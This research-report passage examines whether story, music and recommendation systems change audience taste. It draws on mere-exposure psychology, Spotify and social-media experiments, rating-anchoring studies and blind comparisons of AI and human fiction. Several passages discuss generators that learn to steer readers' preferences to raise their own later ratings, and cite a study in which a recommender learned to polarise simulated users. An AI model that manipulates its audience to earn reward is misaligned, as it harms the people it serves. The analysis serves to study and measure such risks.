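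An experiment to test for steering would need at least two generators that differ only in how many later stories count in their training. One could receive credit for each story alone, and the other for the next ten stories as well. Each would write for a separate, randomly assigned group of readers. If the second generator steers its readers, its ratings should start lower than the first's and later overtake them, and its readers' taste should change in the direction that makes its later stories score well. The stories would have to be self-contained so that later ones could not score higher because earlier ones had set up their plots. Readers who leave would have to stay in the analysis, because otherwise the second generator could appear to earn higher ratings by driving away the people who disliked its early work.

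## How exposure changes what people like

The examples so far have assumed that a generator's works change its audience's taste. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1960s, mostly with words, faces and paintings. Their experiments show that repetition often makes people like a thing more but can also bore them. They also show that how people attend to a work can matter as much as how often they encounter it.

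### Mere exposure

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), which is about how recommender systems change preferences, introduces the effect with a story from early 1967, when a student at Oregon State University attended a speech class inside a large black bag that showed only their bare feet. Classmates were hostile at first and later became friendly.

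The psychologist Robert Zajonc made the mere exposure effect famous in 1968 by arguing that exposure alone is enough to improve a person's attitude. Experimenters typically show people nonsense words or Chinese characters, some more often than others, and then ask how much they like each one. People tend to prefer the ones they have seen most. Nanay points out in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that the effect can appear even when an image flashes by too fast to notice.

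However, some careful experiments find that repeated exposure doesn't change liking. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a series in which people saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and identified each person's gender to make sure they were paying attention. Five to ten minutes later they rated 48 faces, half of them new. The researchers had followed procedures from studies that did find an effect, yet every experiment gave substantial evidence that repetition had none.

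### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, asked whether exposure helps famous paintings stay famous. He put together 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matched by artist, style, period and subject. To estimate how often people were likely to have seen each picture, he and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. When 166 undergraduates chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more widely reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

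Perhaps publishers reproduce the better pictures, and students prefer those pictures because they are better. Cutting found that children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionism, chose the more often reproduced picture only 51% of the time. He took this as evidence that exposure explains the students' preference, but quality could still explain it, because children may not have learned to see what makes a painting good.

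His lecture experiment is better evidence. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, students saw 12 or 13 pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. The pictures came in pairs, and over the term students saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs, and they preferred the more reproduced one 48% of the time. Students who had taken the course two years earlier, and hadn't been shown the pictures in class, preferred it 57% of the time for the same pairs.

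Three extra showings, about six seconds in total, seem to have shifted choices by nine percentage points. Cutting didn't assign students to the two groups at random, so some other difference between the two years might have contributed. But preference for the more reproduced picture fell in 41 of the 50 pairs where it changed. Quality can't easily explain that, since the pictures were the same in both years.

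### When exposure lowers liking

Every picture in Cutting's study was by a major painter. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tests whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. The researchers used 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work critics dismiss as kitsch, and 12 by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that Millais represented good art and Kinkade bad art. One group saw paintings repeatedly over a semester, and a control group saw each painting once. The groups' average liking, on a scale from 1 to 10, was as follows.

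| Painter | Control group | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on a work's quality. They think repeated viewing helps people notice what is in a painting, so people come to like good paintings more and bad ones less. In a 2013 blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of whether a work is bad.

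The experiment doesn't support that much. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophical critique, points out that the rise for Millais was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between exposure's effects on ratings of the two painters. Students in the control group also liked the Kinkades significantly more than the Millaises, which is a problem for a study that uses Kinkade as its example of bad art. Within the exposed group, students rated both painters' pictures lower when they had seen them five times than when they had seen them once, though the difference for Millais was not significant.

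Another possible explanation is that students got bored of Kinkade, since there were four of his paintings for every one by Millais. An experiment with equal numbers of each could distinguish the effect of boredom from the effect of bad quality.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they see most. So does a 1972 experiment with abstract paintings, in which repetition increased liking if the viewer's first reaction was favourable and reduced it if not. If a generator's early stories irritate readers, more stories of the same kind may therefore increase their dislike.

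### The same work or the same style

A story generator usually shows readers new stories that resemble earlier ones, whereas most of the evidence about art concerns repeated exposure to the same work.

Nanay distinguishes coming to like a particular painting from coming to like other paintings of the same kind. Someone who sees one Sisley landscape every day may grow fond of it without becoming any fonder of Sisley's other landscapes. According to Nanay, all the experiments on exposure and artworks, including those of Cutting and of Meskin and colleagues, tested only liking for works people had already seen. Drift depends on whether liking spreads to new works in the same style.

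The liking that comes from exposure seems to spread to similar things, at least with faces. Nanay cites an experiment in which people who had seen several faces came to prefer a composite of them that they had never seen before. He also suggests that critics who trained on the European art films of the 1960s like the recent films of Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami because they are composed in a similar way. The same could plausibly happen to a generator's audience, but exposure may not explain the critics' taste, since they chose their profession and may have liked such films from the start.

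### Why easy works please

A common explanation of the mere exposure effect is processing fluency, the ease with which people perceive and understand a work. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Rolf Reber and colleagues review evidence that people prefer things that are easier to process. On this account, repetition increases liking because each exposure makes a work easier to process. The account also explains why people like clear outlines, familiar symbols and typical examples of a category.

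Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) apply this idea to language models in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. Training a model to predict the next word favours common phrasing, and training it on human feedback favours what most people like. Klinge and colleagues argue that both kinds of training push models towards competent, conventional work that takes little effort to understand, while an unfamiliar style takes more.

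This gives a generator an incentive to write easy stories even if taste never changes. In the earlier example, the loss included a term that made demanding stories harder to write well. Through fluency, readers' enjoyment may contribute to such a term, because a demanding story can match what they want and still tire them.

Repetition can also help demanding works. A simple drawing is easy to take in the first time, so it has little room to become easier, while a complicated one may grow more appealing over several viewings. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered two decades of exposure research. Cutting reports that six of its nine studies on this question found a stronger exposure effect for complex material than for simple.

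Research on paintings is less consistent. Cutting cites two experiments on abstract paintings, from 1970 and 1972, that reached opposite conclusions about whether viewers prefer complex ones. In his own study, 112 students judged which picture in each pair was more complex, and their answers had no significant relation to their preferences. They seemed to judge complexity by counting people and objects, so they may have rated a crowded picnic scene as complex even if it didn't demand much of the viewer.

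Liking may also be the wrong thing to measure. In one set of experiments, repetition didn't make people like the material more, and three repetitions made them find it less moving. A generator trained on enjoyment ratings would get no signal that readers found its output less moving.

### Boredom and the inverted U

If fluency were the whole story, people would enjoy a song most on the thousandth hearing. A meta-analysis published in 2017 fitted 268 curves of liking against exposure, using data from 81 articles, and found that liking usually rises and then falls. A simple formula with this shape is

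$$L(n) = L_0 + an - bn^2$$

where $L_0$ is how much somebody likes a thing at first, $n$ is the number of exposures, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. Liking peaks at $n = a/2b$. With invented values of 0.2 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$, it rises by one point over ten exposures and is back where it started after twenty. Further exposures make the person like the thing less than they did at first.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained such curves in terms of arousal. Novel and complex works are more arousing, and people most enjoy a moderate level of arousal. Repetition makes a work less novel and easier to follow, so it becomes less arousing. A dense piano piece may be too hard to follow at first, become enjoyable after several hearings, and only later grow dull. A jingle may be near its most enjoyable on first hearing and become less enjoyable with repetition.

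On Berlyne's account, people should get bored of easy works sooner. This is its clearest conflict with the fluency account, on which an easy work should keep its appeal as long as it stays easy.

The evidence from music is mixed. The 2017 meta-analysis found the inverted U for visual material but not for sounds. In separate listening experiments, attentive listeners' liking rose and then fell with repeated exposure, but mainly for the most realistic music. The curve was weaker or absent for more artificial sounds. Many laboratory studies use artificial sounds, which might explain why the meta-analysis found no curve for sounds.

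A generator can also avoid boring people without offering anything more demanding. If listeners tire of a song, the generator can produce another with the same structure and a new melody, and their boredom may not carry over. How soon people tire of a style therefore matters more here than how soon they tire of a song. The Kinkade experiment is only weak evidence that people can tire of a style, because it can't separate boredom from dislike.

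### Acquired taste

People also come to enjoy things by learning to notice more in them. A listener new to jazz may hear a long solo as a stream of notes, and a year later enjoy hearing the player keep bending a tune and returning to it. This differs from mere exposure, in which a work becomes more pleasant although the person may notice nothing new in it.

While planning their research, Meskin and colleagues considered paintings by Armen Eloyan as possible examples of bad art. As they kept looking, they came to like the paintings, finding some of them smart, funny or quirky, and dropped them from the study. They took their growing liking as a sign that the paintings weren't bad, though mere exposure could have produced the same change. An observer would find it hard to tell whether somebody has discovered a work's merits or just got used to it.

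Researchers can test whether liking depends on more than the number of viewings by holding that number constant and varying what people do with a work. In one experiment, people who repeatedly evaluated portraits came to prefer the more challenging ones to those that were easy to take in. People who merely saw the portraits or judged how familiar they were did not develop this preference. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments with simpler material, such as letters and abstract images, in which liking rose more when people mentally rehearsed what they had seen. Nanay adds that the exposure effect disappears if people don't attend to the thing at all.

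These findings suggest that an audience's taste depends partly on how it reads or listens. Two people could hear the same hundred generated songs, one while doing housework and the other to learn to play them, and end up with different tastes. A record of which songs each person heard would not show how they had listened.

As Nanay recounts, the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin argued in 1909 that students should compare many works as examples of a style, rather than encounter assorted masterpieces by chance. He believed this would teach them to recognise and appreciate new works in that style. If he was right, a generator could teach a difficult style very well, because it can produce as many examples as a learner needs and increase the difficulty gradually.

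A generative model would be unlikely to learn to build its audience's taste for difficult works if it were rewarded for each work separately, because the first ones would score poorly. People can enjoy easy works immediately, without learning how.

An acquired taste for demanding works might also fade if people read easier ones instead. A reader who is out of practice with long sentences may find them slow, enjoy them less, and so read even fewer. This is an inference from how other skills decline without practice, and none of the exposure experiments described here tests it. If it happens, tastes could drift toward easy works faster than they drift back, since a reader might come to enjoy easy stories after only a few but would need renewed practice to enjoy demanding ones again.

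### How long the effects last

Cutting's students made their choices 12 to 84 days after seeing the pictures, a longer delay than any in Bornstein's meta-analysis. The effect therefore lasted at least a couple of weeks, and perhaps much of the term, but he tested these students only once. In the research he reviews, exposure has weak effects after short delays and stronger ones after delays of up to two weeks.

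People may prefer widely reproduced pictures because of exposure over many years, but they would show the same preference if the effect of each exposure wore off within a month and they kept seeing the pictures. Similarly, if people use a generator every day, its effect on their taste could look permanent while they use it and disappear soon after they stop.

### Does taste move towards whatever people see most?

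Wei and colleagues' theory of co-evolving taste, described earlier, moves taste a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the model's average output in every round. Cutting's lecture experiment allows a rough estimate of such a fraction. Without the slides, students chose the less reproduced picture 43% of the time. With them, it made up 80% of the showings in class and students chose it 52% of the time. If their choices were moving towards the share of showings, they covered

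$$\frac{0.52 - 0.43}{0.80 - 0.43} \approx 0.24$$

or about a quarter of the distance in a term. In the example with two kinds of story, the audience's early favourite survived at $\beta = 0.3$ and lost at $\beta = 0.4$. The comparison is loose, because a round of retraining has no fixed length and the students were choosing among pictures they had already seen. A generator's $\beta$ would have to describe how taste shifts towards new works in the same style, and none of these art experiments measured that.

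The direction of the movement is also uncertain. In the equation, taste always moves towards the output, however long exposure lasts and whatever people thought of the works at first. If liking follows an inverted U as exposure increases, taste would move towards the output and then away from it, so $\beta$ would have to shrink and eventually turn negative. It could be negative from the start if people's first impression was bad. If demanding works please only people who engage with them, $\beta$ should be larger for easy works than for hard ones, at least among casual readers.

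Ratings can also change because of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's enjoyment to return to its usual level after things get better or worse. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* also considers this effect, which the equation leaves out. Readers who get excellent stories every day may come to expect them and go back to giving four stars. The company could then see its average rating fall while its stories were still improving.

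## What recommender systems have shown about preference change

Most of the exposure experiments in the last section involved no more than a few hundred people and a limited set of pictures. Recommender systems affect what hundreds of millions of people encounter every day, and the companies that run them can test changes on large random groups.

The claim that recommenders change people's preferences can mean that they change what people consume, that they change what people like, or that companies train them in ways that reward changing what people like. There is good evidence that recommenders change what people consume, but much less on whether they change what people like. Companies that describe training recommenders for long-term reward say little about taste.

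### What people play

In spring 2019 Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week test on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. For about half of the subscribers, a neural network picked the podcasts using each person's music history. The rest saw the podcasts most popular with users of the same age group, gender and country.

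Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from 0.077 to about 0.099 per user. The gain came from people who would otherwise have played none, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Listeners who saw the personalised shelf also played a narrower range of podcasts. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero for someone who plays only one category and highest for someone who plays all categories equally. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalisation. The two groups weren't fully comparable, because personalisation drew in people who wouldn't have started otherwise, but the researchers also estimated a fall among those who would have listened either way. Differences between listeners in what they played grew by about 6%.

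Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, had far more data but no random assignment for this question. They studied over 100 million subscribers who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks. They mapped songs so that those often on the same playlists were close together, then measured how widely each user's songs were spread. For nearly all users, the songs they found on their own were more varied than those an algorithm or editor chose for them. Users whose listening broadened over a year had moved away from playlists chosen for them and towards their own collections. They caution that the recommendations may not be the cause, because people may use them when they want more of the same and search when they want something different.

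Recommenders don't always narrow what people consume. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which YouTube's recommendations made video viewing more diverse in 2010. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment with the opposite result to theirs, in which individuals' choices stayed as varied or became more varied while total consumption became more concentrated. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption*, a 2020 working paper, adjusts for the larger choice of music on Spotify and finds that people who join the service listen less alike, and increasingly so over time. This matches one of the podcast test's results.

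### Why clicks can't separate taste from supply

What people play depends on what they like and on what the service puts in front of them. Suppose a service recommends only jazz and pop. Let $s$ be the share of recommendations that are jazz, and $v$ a listener's taste for jazz on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple rule for the share of plays that go to jazz is

$$J = \frac{s\,v}{s\,v + (1-s)(1-v)}$$

With $s$ and $v$ both at 0.5, half of the plays are jazz. Jazz would rise to three-quarters of the plays if the listener's taste rose to 0.75 while the recommendations stayed the same, or if the recommendations shifted to 75% jazz while taste stayed the same. Either change would produce the same plays, so the plays alone are not enough to tell which one happened.

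A platform can't easily correct for supply, even though it knows what it recommended. It chose the recommendations based on earlier clicks, so supply and taste are correlated in its records. Ratings have a related weakness, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like (*You Know What You Will Like*, 2026). A viewer who has started to enjoy westerns might never rate one, so the change wouldn't appear in the data.

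Researchers can mistake new information for new taste even in a clean experiment on choices. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) hypothesizes that a recommendation shifts people's estimates of a product's quality towards the platform's prediction, and that trying one product makes people less uncertain about similar ones. Someone who listens to more jazz after hearing one good record may have had the taste all along without knowing that jazz would satisfy it.

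Holtz and colleagues looked for a change in taste by counting podcast streams that began outside the home page, where the experiment hadn't altered anything. These rose by 10.5%, and their variety fell by 3.3%. The researchers conclude that recommendations might affect users' preferences. However, Spotify hid the recommendation shelf once a user played or followed any podcast, so anyone who wanted the second episode had to find it another way, such as through search or their library. Some of the increase could therefore have come from people continuing podcasts they had found on the shelf.

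The effects shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. If two weeks of personalised recommendations had changed what people liked, the effects should have lasted longer. But in late May Spotify gave all users the personalised shelf, which would have made the two groups more alike even if their tastes still differed.

Simulations show that recommenders can change what people consume without changing their tastes. In a 2018 simulation, Allison Chaney and colleagues repeatedly retrained recommenders on the choices of artificial users, which were partly influenced by the recommenders' earlier suggestions. The choices became more alike than the users' preferences justified, and the extra similarity didn't make the users better off. The simulation assumes that each user has fixed preferences, knows them imperfectly, and is more likely to pick items near the top of the recommendations.

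Other simulations assume that taste does change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a model in which preferences gradually shift towards recommended items, and another in which users accept recommendations that match their current beliefs and reject those that don't. Simulations can therefore produce narrower consumption with or without a change in taste, so narrowing on a real platform doesn't show which model is right.

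### Displayed ratings and reported liking

An experiment comes closer to taste if it asks people how much they liked something after they have seen it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, reported three such experiments in 2011. They published a journal version in 2013 under the title *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

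In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Some of them first read a made-up claim that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high prediction, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw none.

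In the second experiment, 197 people received predictions from a real recommender, which the researchers sometimes raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Relative to the real predictions, people who saw a raised prediction again gave ratings about half a star higher than those who saw a lowered one. An accurate prediction had no detectable effect. In the third, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. On average, each star of shift moved the rating by 0.35 stars in the same direction.

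The predictions may have changed the ratings people reported without changing how much they enjoyed the episode. Some participants in the sitcom experiment saw the prediction after the episode, too late to affect how they watched it, and the effect was about as large as when others saw it beforehand (3.43 against 2.88). The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the system as an early test version. Both findings suggest that people unsure of their own opinion treated a credible prediction as a hint. The experiments didn't test whether people would still like the sitcom more a month later or prefer other shows like it, so they are weak evidence of a change in taste as this report uses the word.

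They are much better evidence that ratings can go wrong as a training signal. Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far a recommender could pull people by repeatedly giving biased predictions. If the figure of 0.35 holds each time, it could not pull them very far. Suppose a service overestimates a viewer's liking for a kind of show by one star, displays that prediction, and uses the viewer's new rating as its next prediction. The error falls to 0.35 stars, then to 0.12, and soon disappears. In the meantime, the system looks more accurate than it is, because the viewer's first rating is only 0.65 stars from a prediction that was one star too high.

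Deliberate inflation would last longer. If the service always displayed one star more than its own estimate, ratings would settle at about 0.54 stars too high ($0.35/0.65$), with no improvement in the shows and no change in taste.

A company that trains a story generator on reader ratings could avoid this problem by hiding predicted and average scores until readers give their own. Correcting the ratings later is harder. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm for correcting them and found the approach "very problematic", probably because the size of the effect varies between people and items.

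### Experiments on social media feeds

The largest experiments on whether feeds change people's minds have measured political opinions instead of taste. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. After three months, their political knowledge and how polarised they were had not changed significantly.

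Experiments in 2025 found small effects or none. Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions, though exposure was brief. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days to show more or fewer posts hostile to the other party. This changed the volunteers' feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

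Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a seven-week experiment on X. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, while switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. The brief change in recommendations had a lasting effect on which posts people saw, and a researcher who looked only at later clicks could easily mistake this for a lasting change in taste.

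The null results on political views may not apply to creative work. People's political views are often tied to their identity and their friends, and they hear arguments about politics from many other sources. A listener may have no settled opinion about ambient music and little reason to defend one, so taste could be easier to change. Guess and colleagues' experiment also measured the effect of removing an algorithm that people had already used for years. If tastes change slowly and the changes last, removing the algorithm for three months wouldn't reveal how much it had already changed them.

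Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan of a band over a single weekend. This surely happens to some people, but the paper does not test how often, or how many of those fans would have found the band anyway.

### What companies reward

The recommenders in the two Spotify studies had short-term goals. The podcast model predicted which podcasts a user would follow, and Spotify computed its recommendations before the test and didn't update them during it. Anderson and colleagues trained one of their song-ranking models to predict whether a listener would finish a song. Such training doesn't reward a model for steering listeners' tastes, although those tastes may still drift.

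Anderson and colleagues also compared ranking songs by similarity to a listener's past choices with ranking them by popularity, in a one-week test on 540,000 users of the free version. Ranking by similarity raised streams by 25.7% for people with narrow listening habits but only 10.0% for people with broad ones. Narrow tastes therefore seem easier to serve with this method, which suggests that a recommender rewarded for streams over several months could increase its reward by narrowing listeners' tastes.

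Rewarding a recommender system for keeping subscribers might instead broaden their taste, if broad listening makes people more loyal. At the same level of activity, users with broad habits were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify over the following year, and free users with broad habits were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that broad listening causes loyalty, because enthusiastic music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

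Some companies train recommenders for long-term results. In 2019 Google researchers described SlateQ, a method that estimates the long-term value of a set of recommendations, and tested it in live experiments on YouTube. SlateQ belongs to the same family of methods as the one that learned to polarise simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's user-tampering study. In 2023 Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao described a podcast recommender at Spotify that optimises listening over months. It did better on long-term measures than a system trained on short-term ones.

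In Krueger and colleagues' terms, such training can reveal an incentive to change taste if one is present. It can also reward harmless behavior, such as introducing someone to a podcast with 200 episodes they will enjoy. To distinguish this from changing taste, a company would have to measure taste separately from listening, for instance by asking a random sample of users to choose among unfamiliar podcasts before and after several months of recommendations.

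### From recommenders to generators

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that personal AI assistants pose "a qualitatively different risk" from recommenders because assistants generate information and put it in context. Their paper is a mathematical study of values and has no data on what audiences like. For novels, music and video, some differences between generators and recommenders may make generators more likely to change tastes, while others may make them less likely to.

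**A generator isn't limited to a catalogue.** A recommender can change the mix of works people see, but it can't make the works simpler or more alike. The catalogue limits drift in a similar way to reference data when a generator is retrained, and a generator that learns mainly from responses to its own output has no such limit. This strengthens the inference from recommenders to generators, though less for music than for novels or for film and television. Spotify already had over 50 million songs in 2019, so listeners rarely ran out of songs in a style they liked. By contrast, a reader can finish everything by a favourite novelist in a few months, and film and television are so expensive to make that many possible kinds of programme don't exist.

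**A generator can make a work for one person.** This could weaken the inference. Tomašev and colleagues model a user with values $V$ and an assistant with an estimate $M$ of those values. Leaving out other influences and applying the same equations to taste gives

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly the generator's works pull the reader and $\lambda$ is how fast the generator learns. If the estimate is right at the start, neither value moves. If a reader's taste for demanding stories is 1, the generator's first guess is 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, both settle at 0.95. A generator for a mass audience would keep pulling that reader towards the average.

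A personal generator that only matches its reader might therefore preserve taste. It could even preserve it too well, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant's outdated picture of a user can hold back changes the user would otherwise make. The generator would stop preserving taste if it learned to aim for tastes that are easier to satisfy than the reader's own. Personal works are easiest to imagine in music, where people already listen alone to playlists made for them. They would matter less for novels and films that people want to discuss with friends who have read or seen them.

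**Undemanding works may be easier to generate well.** A recommender can deliver a difficult symphony as easily as a jingle, because both already exist. A generator has to produce the work itself, so the extra difficulty adds to its loss, as in the earlier example of demanding stories. This can give it an incentive to shift audiences toward easier works. The incentive strengthens the inference most for long videos and for novels, where a demanding plot has to hold together for hundreds of pages. It matters less for songs, which are short enough that a model may soon produce an intricate one as reliably as a simple one. If better models close the gap in other media, the incentive will weaken there too.

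Users of a generator often write the prompt and choose among several results. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A generator could therefore change users' tastes through choice as well as exposure. The inference is stronger for songs and short videos, which people can generate and compare in minutes, than for novels, which take too long to read for people to compare several versions.

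**A generator may reach each person less often.** The subscribers in Anderson and colleagues' data played about 25 songs a day on average. Someone who reads one generated novel a month would take two years to read about that many works. Each novel occupies a reader for hours, but it gives the developer far fewer chances to learn what changes that reader's taste. This weakens the inference a great deal for novels and films, less for music, and hardly at all for short videos that people watch by the dozen. How much it weakens the inference also depends on how the works reach people. If a streaming service adds generated songs to its playlists, listeners could hear them as often as any others, and the recommender would determine how often.

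## What audiences make of AI-generated poems, stories, images and music

A generator can change people's taste only if they encounter its works, and audience response rewards the generator only if people like those works. Readers often prefer AI-generated stories to human-written ones when they aren't told which is which. Yet survey companies find that more people dislike the idea of AI-generated music than welcome it, and that the gap widened during 2025. These findings are compatible because blind comparisons measure how much people like a work, while the surveys measure how they feel about its origin.

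### Blind comparisons of stories and poems

Klinge and colleagues argue that training pushes language models towards easy, conventional prose, and they also tested how readers respond to it. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reduced each story to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In the main study, 101 readers compared the stories in pairs without knowing where they came from. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of 505 votes.

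The human stories had already impressed a competition jury, so weak human writing is an unlikely explanation. But the jury never compared them with GPT-4o's, and it may have valued things the readers missed. The readers spent an average of 22 minutes reading and rating about 5,000 words, which left little time to reread. Some of the exposure experiments described earlier found that complex works gain more from repetition than simple ones, so a second reading might have helped the human stories.

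Ten story pairs from one model and one set of prompts are also a small basis for a general claim about fiction. Klinge and colleagues calculated their margin of error, from 63% to 71%, as if every vote were independent, but each reader cast about five votes and each pair received about fifty. The uncertainty about results for another ten stories is larger.

Similarly, Klinge and colleagues report that Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by human poets, and were more likely to think the AI poems were written by humans. Readers often assumed that the poems they preferred were by people. In a 2023 study, also on short stories, readers preferred stories written entirely by a language model to stories partly written by people.

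ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have released several generations of models since GPT-4o. Klinge and colleagues consider their findings representative of language models in general. Newer models may write better, but they may also have a different style, so the 67% figure could be higher or lower with them.

### What readers call kitsch

Klinge and colleagues also asked which story in each pair was kitschier. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. According to the philosopher Tomas Kulka, kitsch presents a subject that reliably triggers a stock emotion, uses a conventional and instantly recognisable style, and adds nothing to what the audience already associates with the subject.

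In one of the human stories, a man drinks on a park bench and later shouts a girl's name in a playground, and the reader has to work out what happened. GPT-4o summarised it as a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair" over a death that his negligence had caused, then wrote its own version from that summary alone. In the new story, a father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and finally feels a flicker of resolve to change. The summary may have made this version more sentimental, because it spelled out feelings that the original mostly implied.

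In a pilot study with 60 readers, 50.7% of the votes named the AI story as the kitschier one. This near-even split may partly reflect different ideas of kitsch, since the definitions readers wrote down differed greatly. In the main study, each reader therefore chose one of four definitions before voting.

| What readers meant by kitsch | Readers | Judged the AI story kitschier | Preferred the AI story after judging it kitschier | Preferred the AI story after judging the human story kitschier |
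|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Quirky, with niche appeal | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

(The last two columns are estimates that adjust for differences between readers and between story pairs.)

Overall, 59.5% of votes in the main study named the AI story as kitschier. That figure depends on how many readers chose each definition, so it wouldn't apply to a group with a different idea of kitsch. The preference for the AI stories varied much less, from roughly 60% to 72% across the four groups.

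Readers who took kitsch to mean bad writing usually called the human story kitsch, so they thought GPT-4o wrote better than the competition winners. Readers who took it to mean sentimentality nearly always called the AI story kitsch, but still preferred it more often than not. Either group's enjoyment ratings would have favored GPT-4o. Klinge and colleagues warn researchers against judging the artistic value of AI-generated work by enjoyment alone, and the warning applies equally to developers who want to use ratings to improve a generator's stories.

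These readers were mostly choosing between stories they had never seen before, so the experiment had little chance to change their taste. A generator can therefore score well from the start by producing the accessible, emotional stories that people already like. High ratings for such stories are not evidence that taste has drifted, let alone that a generator has steered it.

People's liking for kitsch may also change for reasons unrelated to exposure. Stefan Ortlieb, one of the researchers, has proposed with Claus-Christian Carbon that people want more kitsch when they feel vulnerable and less when they feel safe and self-sufficient. If so, ratings for comforting stories might rise in a frightening year and fall afterwards, regardless of what the generator produced.

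### Does ease of reading explain the preference?

These results fit well with processing fluency, the idea introduced earlier that people enjoy what they can process easily. Porter and Machery found that readers preferred the AI poems because they were more straightforward and accessible. In the story experiment, 17 readers defined kitsch as ease of reading, so their answers about kitsch in effect showed which story they found easier. When they thought the AI story was easier, they preferred it 80% of the time.

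Even when these readers thought the human story was easier, they preferred the AI story 52% of the time. If ease alone had decided their preference, that figure would have been close to zero. Including the cases where they thought the AI story was easier, they preferred the easier story about 70% of the time. Ease seems to matter, but the AI stories must have had some other appeal, such as stronger emotions or more hopeful endings.

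The direction of cause is also uncertain. People may find a story easy to read because they are enjoying it, just as readers of the poems seem to have decided that the ones they liked must be human. Seventeen people are too few to settle the question, and the experiment did not vary ease of reading separately from authorship. A researcher could do so by asking the same model for an easy and a demanding version of each story. If readers preferred the human story to the demanding version, ease would explain much of the AI stories' advantage.

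If people prefer AI stories mainly because they are easy, training on enjoyment would push a generator towards ever easier stories. If people prefer them for their happy endings, training would push towards those instead, and a generator can give a happy ending to a demanding story as well as an easy one.

### Recognising AI works and reacting to the label

Much of the research on images is about whether people can recognise AI works rather than whether they like them. In a 2022 study that Klinge and colleagues cite, most people mistook AI paintings for human ones, but they could still have liked the AI paintings more, less or equally.

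The streaming service Deezer often quotes a similar finding for music. In a November 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI-generated songs and one by a human. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), 97% couldn't tell the difference.

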